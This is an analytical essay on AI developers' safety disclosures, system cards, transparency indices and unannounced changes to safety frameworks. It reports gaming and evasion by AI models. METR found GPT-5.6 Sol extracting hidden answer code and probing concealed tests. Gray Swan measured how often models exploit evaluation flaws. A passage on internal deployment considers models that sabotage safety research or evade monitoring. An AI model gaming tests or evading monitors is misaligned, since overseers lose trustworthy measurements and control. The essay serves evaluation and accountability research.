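Anthropic had a safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for more than two years before California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, and it still describes the policy as voluntary. To meet its legal obligations, it also publishes a *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which sets out how it assesses and limits risks under the California law and the EU's code of practice.

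A company can have innocent reasons to keep its legal and voluntary frameworks separate. If it can be penalised for breaking the legal framework, it has reason to include only commitments it is sure it can keep. In the voluntary framework, it can go further or try out a commitment that it may later need to change. The two can also cover different risks, since legislators and companies do not always worry about the same things.

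Outsiders may not know which framework a statement refers to. Anthropic's September summary reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range for the company's "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". Anthropic considered the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people. The summary doesn't define Tier 2 or name the framework it belongs to. Readers could answer such questions if Anthropic published a one-page table matching the thresholds in the two frameworks. The table would contain only information that Anthropic has already published.

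Having two frameworks is a more serious problem if a company can choose whichever suits it. It could publicise the stricter voluntary promises to customers, then cite the weaker legal ones when defending itself to a regulator. To show that this had happened, an investigator would need to find a promise that the company publicised, left out of the legal framework and then broke.

### What accounting research found

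Accounting researchers have studied long, difficult company reports for much longer than anyone has studied system cards. In 2008, Feng Li found that companies with lower earnings tended to publish annual reports harder to read. Managers may use difficult language to hide bad news, but poor results may also take more explaining.

Li measured difficulty partly with the Fog index, which combines average sentence length with the share of words that have three or more syllables. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald later criticised this measure because many long words in business reports, such as "corporation", are familiar to investors. The index would suit system cards even less, because it would count "cybersecurity" and "evaluation" as difficult but "uplift", which has caused much more confusion, as easy.

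Language can be complicated because it conveys technical information or because it obscures bad news. In 2018, Brian Bushee, Ian Gow and Daniel Taylor separated these two kinds of complexity in companies' calls with financial analysts. The informative kind was associated with smaller differences in what investors knew about the company, while the obscuring kind was associated with larger ones. A study that measured only total complexity would have mixed these opposite relationships.

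Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, found that companies with very good or very bad news publish more complicated reports than those in between. They sorted quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price moved around the earnings announcement. On four measures of complexity, the groups at either end scored higher than those in the middle. The differences were small, however, with every group's average Fog score between roughly 19.5 and 19.65.

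They explain this with a model in which a manager has to disclose some news but can choose how. All investors learn a little from a simple report. Experts learn much more from a technical report, but other investors can't understand it. The manager can also pad the report with irrelevant detail, which experts recognise but other investors can't distinguish from useful technical information.

In the model, a manager with excellent news writes a technical report so that experts fully appreciate it. A manager with terrible news pads the report so that fewer investors understand how bad things are. A manager with only moderately bad news does better with a simple report, because experts who notice padding will assume the news is terrible. The model implies that investors shouldn't treat complexity as bad news in itself, and in some circumstances a complicated report raises the share price on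 average.

The same reasoning could apply to system cards, since a developer with strong evidence of safety may need many pages to present it. But this will be harder to test, because Aghamolla and Smith could use share prices as an independent measure of how good or bad the news was, and nothing comparable exists for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. Researchers could instead ask experts who don't know which developer wrote a system card to mark the passages that help them check its conclusions. If the unmarked passages were concentrated around bad results, this would suggest obfuscation much more strongly than a high page count would.

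### The case for long documents

Some of the closest readers of system cards want them to include more. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz, who reviews major model releases in detail, called OpenAI's shorter card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" and was not confident that the reported tests would have revealed new dangers. He wanted every developer to run all the safety tests that any of them ran, which would make models easier to compare but most cards longer.

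Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for expanding its report on Gemini 4 Argon, writing that more capable models call for more transparency and public accountability. Mowshowitz welcomed the 217 pages but thought they often focused on the wrong details, and he couldn't tell what some of the scores meant. His complaint was about missing explanations, a fault that a shorter report could easily have had too.

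A long document is also easier to check when several people share the work. If three reviewers each have 40 hours and independently check 20 of the 120 claims in the earlier example, they have an 81% chance of finding at least one false claim. The chance rises to 88% if they divide the claims so that no two reviewers check the same one. Even when a page is useful to only one specialist, publishing what she finds can protect everyone else.

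This benefit is smaller when most people rely on the same few reviewers, who also have limited time. In his review of the Fable 5 card, which he counted at 319 pages, Mowshowitz said he would pass quickly over whatever had not changed much since earlier cards. He skipped the introduction to the Opus 5 card as unchanged. These are sensible ways to save time, but they depend on knowing what is new. The introduction to the September card includes a new statement, absent from the Opus 5 introduction, that outside evaluators' findings contribute to Anthropic's decisions about whether to launch a model. A reader used to skipping the introduction would miss it.

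Developers could make it safer for reviewers to skip parts of a system card by listing what changed since the previous one. Anthropic already includes a log of corrections in some cards, and the log for Opus 4.6 records a change as small as a score corrected from 70.7% to 70.6%. A similar list of new tests, dropped tests and rewritten claims would save reviewers time without removing anything from the document.

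### Can language models do the reading?

Language models could help most with finding and comparing passages. Suppose a tool reads all 120 claims in the earlier example and flags each false claim with a probability of two in three and each true claim with a probability of one in ten. It will flag about 14 claims, which the reviewer can check in about 28 hours. The tool has a 96% chance of flagging at least one false claim, whereas she had a 42% chance of finding one by choosing claims at random. If the tool is no more likely to flag a false claim than a true one, her chance returns to 42%.

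Which of these is closer to the truth probably depends on what is wrong with the claim. A language model may detect that the summary contradicts a table 150 pages later, or that a July rating differs from one in August, but it can't detect from the document alone that graders marked answers wrongly, or that the developer ran a test and never mentioned it. Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful information about each model onto something the size of a trading card, and many of the obstacles they describe had little to do with length. Developers had run different tests, or the same test under different conditions, and reading faster would not solve that problem.

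Samadi began work on his audit framework with a "Deep Research" dossier. Several companies use that name for AI tools that search the web and write reports. When he checked the dossier against the original documents, he found that it gave the wrong date for OpenAI's safety framework and relied on an outdated version of Google DeepMind's. Both mistakes were about which version of a document was current, and such mistakes are easier to make when documents are scattered. He caught them by opening the originals, which busy readers hope to avoid doing.

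NVIDIA has tested a tool that uses language models for a related task, writing model cards from a project's code and documentation. The tool completed 91% of the card with 76% accuracy. Without documentation, it still completed 61%, but its accuracy fell to 28%. If tools that read system cards behave the same way, they will be least reliable where the developer has disclosed least, and they may give readers confident answers when the information is missing. NVIDIA ran the test on its own product, and the figures appear in an AI-generated summary labeled as possibly incomplete.

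AI developers have also started using their own models as reviewers. Anthropic's recent system cards contain a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", in which Claude comments on the company's alignment assessment. This could expose mistakes before publication, but it isn't independent evidence, since Anthropic trained the reviewer and decides what to show it. An outsider would do better to use a model from another company and ask it for the exact passage behind each answer.

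A fluent summary might also make readers overconfident. Participants in Jin and colleagues' experiment trusted their own hurried arithmetic even though they knew that long reports usually hid low numbers, and people may similarly trust a well-written summary. Researchers could test this by planting a few errors in a long system card and giving it to two groups of reviewers, only one with an AI assistant. They would record how many errors each group found and how confident its members were that they had found them all.

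## Selective detail

Selective detail means reporting some results precisely while leaving readers with a wrong picture of the rest. A reviewer could check every claim in a system card, find them all correct and still misjudge the model, because the developer chose which results to include. Suppose a developer tests a model in ten languages and reports only that it refused 98% of harmful requests in English. If it refused only 60% in the other nine, the published figure is accurate and anyone can reproduce it, but many readers will assume it applies to the model in general.

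A report is selective in this sense if a reader who learned the missing results would interpret the published one differently. An omission alone isn't enough, because every document leaves something out. If the model had refused 97% to 99% of harmful requests in every language, reporting only the English figure would have saved space without misleading readers.

### Choices that shape the picture

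Developers choose which tests to report. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined what 13 companies disclosed about their main models. Twelve had published capability results, but only four had tested the model's risks before release and published the results at release. The researchers point out that good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas reporting its risks could expose the company to lawsuits. Developers do sometimes publish unfavourable results, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

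The developer may also test a version of the model that customers never use. Full testing can take weeks, and the developer may keep training the model during that time. It may also change the model again after launch without changing the name. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on how well they disclose changes after launch. Their average score was 44% of the available points, and scores ranged from about 22% for Meta to 62% for OpenAI. Companies that host other developers' models often didn't fully disclose whether they had compressed a model to make it cheaper to run. A safety result for the original may not hold for the compressed version.

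Safeguards can change a result even more. Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 dangerous questions and correctly answers 12 of the other 20. Its score of 6% looks like a lack of knowledge, but it correctly answered 60% of the questions it attempted. If the refused questions are no harder, the model would score about 60% with its refusals removed. The 6% score is a fair measure of what an ordinary user can get from the model, while 60% is a fair measure of what someone who stole a copy could get. A developer that publishes only one of these figures should specify which it is.

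A developer can also make a model look safer than it is by reporting only the best of several test runs. If each attack on a model has a 30% chance of success, a test of 100 attacks will usually find between 21 and 39 successes. A developer that ran the test five times and reported only the lowest count would report about 25 successes on average, instead of 30.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose a tester tries 31 ways of hijacking an AI agent, and 30 never work but one works 60% of the time. The average success rate is about 2%, but an attacker would use the one that works. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, accounted for this when it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, by reporting the success rate of the best of 31 public attacks for each scenario. It chose that attack using a separate set of trials so that luck would not inflate the result. Z.ai had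 published no results on agent security.

Finally, developers choose when to publish. Buyers and journalists look most closely at a model at launch, so a complete report published two months later may correct few first impressions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was so late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments to release them, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

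Each of these choices can have an innocent explanation, such as a test that broke, a version that changed at the last minute or a report that took longer than planned. But the developer knows which choice it made and can usually describe it in a sentence.

### One model, three time horizons

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on which runs count. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

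Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, and succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 50% if they discard the four runs in which it cheated. Depending on the scoring, the task is therefore beyond the model's 50% time horizon, within it or exactly at it.

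METR calculated Sol's time horizon in all three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | What a reader might conclude from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol can do about a day and a half of a person's work |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol can do nearly two weeks of work |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Sol can do nearly seven weeks of work |

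A reader who saw only the first estimate, 11.3 hours, would have thought Sol unremarkable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes that figure as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Claude Mythos. The last estimate, seen alone, would have suggested that AI had suddenly become able to do whole projects. A developer could have accurately quoted the low figure to a regulator and the high one to investors.

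None of the scoring rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does a task as instructed, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to succeed without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

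METR published all three estimates but considered none of them robust. It warned that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. It still concluded that Sol was not capable enough to fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. Readers who accept this conclusion are therefore relying partly on the developer's own tests.

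OpenAI could also have influenced what readers saw. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If developers used such rights to block unfavourable reports, the published evaluations would give too favourable a picture overall, even though each one was honest.

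### What 13 companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published since 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is a broader measure of what companies leave out. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it.

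Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent that found some material they had missed. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could contest their scores or disclose more before publication, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

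The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney scored 14 each.

| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| How the company releases and updates the model | 69% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% |
| Risks | 32% |
| How the company acquired its training data | 31% |
| Who uses the model and for what products | 29% |
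| Computing power and energy used in training | 26% |
| Amount and type of usage | 25% |
| Size and content of the training data | 15% |

Companies disclose most about rules and procedures, and least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. Eight of the 13 companies listed their safeguards, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well theirs worked, and none of the three published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

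Companies have obvious reasons for some of this silence. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data, and companies that have spent heavily on computing power may not want competitors to know how they use it. Security is a less convincing reason than it might seem. Anthropic and Google both cite it when they decline to disclose other things, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that item.

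IBM earned all 34 points for resources, which shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its model cost only $10 million in total, so it had less to lose by disclosing the details than a company with a much more expensive model would. Its reports are better evidence of what companies can feasibly disclose about small models than about the most advanced ones.

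The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The 2025 figure suggests a sharp fall in transparency, but it is not strictly comparable with the 2024 figure because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, often making them stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list those it specifically trained the model to have.

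The set of companies scored also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes four companies for the first time: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%. This may have lowered scores, because companies had used their 2024 reports to disclose information they had never published.

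At least some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model, but not those of its 2025 model. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stricter indicators alone seem unlikely to explain drops that large, since several other companies lost fewer than ten points. Still, quoting the overall fall from 58 to 40 without mentioning the new indicators is itself a use of selective detail. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which still treated the 2025 edition as current in October 2026, does mention them.

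### Safety results from nine Chinese developers

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the firm found a published safety result for a specific model in 31 cases (3.6%). The result was available at or before launch in only nine of these cases (1.1% of all releases). The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

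According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis searched the model cards, release notes and technical reports of 741 models meant for products and 116 meant for research. It accepted as disclosure either a number or a substantive finding on a topic such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities, but not a general statement that the developer had trained or tested the model for safety.

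SemiAnalysis also did not extend a result for a company's main model to other versions or sizes. If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes a thorough test of only the largest, it gets credit for one release in ten, or 10%. The rule is defensible because a smaller version may behave differently, but a low percentage can reflect a long product list as well as a lack of testing. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because they name and count versions differently.

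The count also doesn't measure how much testing the companies did in private. CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, has tested Chinese models and found high risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's published results are anonymous. A buyer can learn that some models are risky from these results, but usually not which ones.

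SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count can't show that Chinese companies disclose less. The leading American companies publish system cards for some of their major models, but they also release many smaller versions, and the same strict rule might give them a low percentage too. A comparison limited to each company's most capable models would be more useful. SemiAnalysis did find that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding is better evidence about the gravest risks than the 3.6% figure, because most of the 857 models were probably never capable enough for such tests to matter.

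### Models used only inside the company

Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a company can describe its public models in detail while its staff use a more capable one that outsiders know little about. A reader who relies on the newest system card to judge the company's most dangerous model may be misled, even if the card is accurate. Anthropic's risk reports and California's confidential summaries cover some internal use, but the public can't learn exactly what to expect from either.

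*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes what companies should report about any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models, even if the public can use it too. Such a model could sabotage safety research or corrupt the training data of its successors. The paper also discusses why companies might object.

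| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and how much of the company's internal computing they use | Reveals strategy to competitors and may push them to move faster |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and how long they work without human direction | Reveals trade secrets and may attract public criticism |
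| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Could help an attacker, or the model itself, to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses are forbidden, and how staff report problems | Embarrasses companies with weak procedures, and may discourage them from examining those procedures closely |

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company could also delay some disclosures or report a proportion instead of an amount. They acknowledge that the company's reputation would still be at risk, since a regulator may dislike what it reads. Another risk is that companies will point to a competitor's weaker procedures to excuse their own.

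They suggest reporting whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. If that is too much, they suggest starting with four things: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, which safeguards it uses, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Only the last requires a number. A company could answer the others with general statements such as "we monitor for deception and escalate serious cases", from which outsiders would learn little. The list would be much harder to satisfy with vague wording if it also included the results of the company's attempts to defeat its own monitoring, though the company might have to give some of those results to evaluators in private.

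Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify these reports, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later hold them to a written record. This seems optimistic, because few people outside a company can observe how it uses its models. Giving outsiders direct access is more promising. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

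### Does criticism punish candour?

A developer that publishes a detailed system card gives critics far more to attack than one that publishes nothing. If critics concentrate on the flaws in detailed cards, the most open companies will suffer most, and developers may learn to disclose less. People who want outsiders to scrutinise system cards therefore have reason to worry that their own criticism could discourage disclosure.

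The argument depends on how much a developer loses by staying silent. Suppose publishing a card earns it trust worth 3, but it loses 1 in staff time and 3 in bad publicity when critics find the flaws. Publishing leaves the developer worse off by 1, so it will stay silent if it loses nothing by doing so. If critics made it lose 2 for staying silent, it would do better to publish, even with the same criticism of its card. Critics can therefore protect candour without softening their criticism, provided that companies that disclose nothing fare worse. Sceptical readers also penalise silence in the theory of unravelling.

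Formal ratings seem to favor disclosure over silence. In the Future of Life Institute's safety index of December 2025, Anthropic received the highest grade, although it publishes more material that critics could attack than almost any other company. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had no public safety framework, failed that part of the assessment. The transparency index also gives no points for information a company doesn't disclose, but companies can sometimes avoid being scored. Wan and colleagues left out ten companies that had not taken part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

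News coverage fits the argument better. OpenAI let METR test Sol and told METR about incidents inside the company, which led to The Decoder's headline *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Companies that had not allowed such a test avoided that kind of headline. Sol did have the highest cheating rate among the public models METR had tested, but this doesn't show how it compares with models METR had not tested.

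Testing every company's models in the same way would reduce this disadvantage. In December 2026, UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання* described tests by the company Gray Swan that measured how often models exploit flaws in an evaluation. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models were newer and the tests were different, so the results can't show whether Sol was worse than its rivals in June. But they do show how a comparison can make a developer look good on a subject that had embarrassed it.

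Criticism may not make companies disclose less, even if it is unfair. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after journalists had revealed restrictive terms in it. After the first transparency index gave companies low scores in 2023, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the second. Fewer companies took part in the third, but the reasons given by those that declined included being too busy and not regarding themselves as AI developers, so it is unclear whether fear of a bad score played a part.

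These examples are easier to find than cases where criticism made a company disclose less, because outsiders can see what a company publishes in response to criticism but rarely find out when it drops a paragraph for fear of criticism. The evidence shows that candid companies attract bad publicity that silent ones avoid, but not that this usually makes them less candid.

METR's response to Sol's misbehaviour rewards candour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the problems, because this suggested the company would also catch more serious ones. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is reasonable for a single evaluation, but a developer could cite bad behaviour as evidence that its monitoring works and good behaviour as evidence that its model is safe, so that no result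 would count against it. To prevent this, evaluators could plant known misbehaviour in a sample of runs and measure how much of it the developer's monitoring catches.

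## Unannounced changes to safety commitments

Developers revise their safety frameworks, so checking whether a company kept a promise requires knowing what the promise was at the time. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold didn't apply to coding models. In June 2026, according to Louis Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), xAI replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk. A reader who checked the 2025 release against the 2026 text would find no numerical threshold, and might accuse xAI of breaking a withdrawn promise if they checked a release after the change against the 2025 text.

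xAI made this change in public, since anyone could read the new framework. But it published no account of what was different, so a reader could discover the change only by finding the old version and comparing the two. Most readers will not do this. They rely on the developer's announcement, and if it leaves a change out, they are unlikely to learn of it.

Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a document without giving it a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but Meta made two material changes to a framework it still called version 1.1. One of them narrowed the framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a couple of months apart could therefore have read different commitments.

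Outsiders have built some tools for tracking policy changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists frameworks by version and date. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs Watchtower, which logs alleged violations of AI companies' policies and edits to those policies, including unannounced edits.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report that xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the assessment. They point out that without a change log, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has weakened a good commitment or corrected a badly designed one. A company may also simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

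### Counting silent revisions

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often developers change their safety frameworks without mentioning the changes in their own accounts of what changed. The study covers the frameworks of twelve developers, seven of whom had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, defined as statements in which a company binds itself, even weakly, to a practice.

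A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, or if it alters who has to act or what the company will disclose. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a promise without changing its strength is not. For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn if they read only the developer's account of the revision.

Meta announced one of its changes plainly. It had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and it stated in its change log that the measure was now "Deploy with mitigations." Microsoft changed its commitment to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to every twelve. In its change log, it mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions would be less frequent. OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access"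 and left outside testing to its own discretion. It did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its change log.

If *A* is the number of material changes a developer announced, *P* the number it partly announced and *S* the number it did not mention, the two silent revision rates are:

Strict rate = (*P* + *S*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

Lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

The lenient rate is the share of changes that a reader of the account wouldn't know to look for. The strict rate also includes changes for which the reader would know where to look but not what had happened.

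Suppose a developer revises its framework and writes: "We have updated our testing schedule, strengthened the protection of our models and created an outside review board."

| Old commitment | New commitment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Test every six months | Partly announced |
| One manager must approve copying a model | Two managers must approve it | Announced |
| None | An outside board will review each release | Announced |
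| Outside testers will receive access | Outside testers may receive access | Silent |
| Publish results within 30 days | None | Silent |

The strict rate is (1 + 2)/5, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 2/5, or 40%. Everything the developer wrote is true, but a reader would probably think the framework had become stricter.

### What the study found

Across the eight revisions for which developers published an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

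| Revision | Form of account | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
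| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All | | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

These totals leave out the developers' best and worst practice. The other four revisions Zhu traced were all by xAI, which published no account of them. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. Anthropic published redlines, which mark every insertion and deletion, for five of its eight revisions, and Zhu did not include those in the totals either.

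Zhu checked one redlined revision in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's framework. The redline marked all five new or changed commitments. Under the strict standard, someone who read only the two written summaries that Anthropic published with it would have missed two of the five. But a redline also marks trivial edits, so readers have to work out which edits matter and whether they weaken a commitment.

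An itemised list should be more informative than a narrative, which is usually a blog post. The strict rate was 61% for lists and 70% for narratives, but with only eight revisions this gap could easily be due to chance. Randomly labelling three of the eight as narratives would produce a gap this large about 13% of the time.

Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in an account, which had a rank correlation of −0.58 with the strict rate. But a correlation of that size among eight revisions is not statistically significant, and it shrinks to −0.13 when one divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. It is clearer that length alone doesn't help. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, at more than 14,000 words, left 67% of the changes unidentified by the strict standard, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 left 48%.

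### Are the commitments getting weaker?

Of the 306 existing commitments that developers materially changed, 230 (75%) were weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. Counting each new commitment as a strengthening lowers the share to 48%. Neither percentage reflects how important the commitments were. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, but excluding these cases lowers the 75% only to 70%.

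WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". WBUR wrote that the companies had "quietly backed away" from safety measures, but some of the largest changes were announced by the companies themselves. In 2026, Anthropic published a post explaining why it had stopped promising to pause development, and its chief scientist discussed the decision in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. OpenAI disclosed a new clause that lets it relax safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them, and Fortune (2025) reported the change the next day.

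Anthropic's first framework contained a general commitment to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. The second replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of its revisions. Until 2026, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training, so people could reasonably disagree about how much it had given up.

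Google DeepMind defined one danger threshold as a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, whose definitions it described as "sharpened", it removed both the example and the word "can", so a model would reach the threshold only after someone had used it this way.

By the strict standard, companies did not identify 70% of weakenings (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). By the lenient standard, the shares were almost equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the subject of a change about equally often whether they had weakened or strengthened a commitment, but they were less likely to make the change clear when they had weakened one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, introduced the revision as bringing "a sharper focus", "stronger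 requirements" and "clearer operational guidance". By Zhu's count, the revision weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it changed.

### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic's Claude first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then examined 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, which led to one correction. Claude coded all the commitments three more times without seeing the earlier results. Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes, had Claude code them once more, and reviewed the remaining disagreements.

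This second look lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Most of the lenient rate's drop came from changes that Zhu first considered silent and later partly announced. The lenient rate thus depends heavily on how specific a phrase must be to count as mentioning a change.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and in which direction they went, but less well about whether the developer had announced them. Their agreement on announcement was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings depends on this distinction,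 so it is less certain than the overall rate.

The difference also rests on a small number of changes that strengthened commitments. It appears in seven of the eight revisions, but OpenAI's revision had only two such changes and Anthropic's version 3.0 had only four. Eight tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time. Zhu reports a smaller probability, 2.2%, from a test that treats every change as independent, even though changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement.

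No person other than Zhu coded the commitments independently, and Zhu had designed the rules and had a hypothesis about the result. All the models used as coders were Anthropic's, and Anthropic's revisions account for 42% of the changes in the totals. Repeating the coding with another company's model would be an easy check, and repeating it with human coders would be a better one. Zhu has published the documents, codes and supporting quotations, so others can do both.

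The rates also depend on how coders divide a document into commitments. In the invented revision, a coder could split the promise of access for outside testers into separate promises for biological, cyber and autonomy tests. Four of seven changes would then be silent instead of two of five, and the strict rate would rise from 60% to 71%. Zhu tested this by counting whole sections instead of commitments, and treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. Zhu's strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

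These developers appear to have left about half to two-thirds of their changes unclear. Nobody has measured the same thing in other regulated industries, so it is not known whether this is unusual.

### Losing track or looking good

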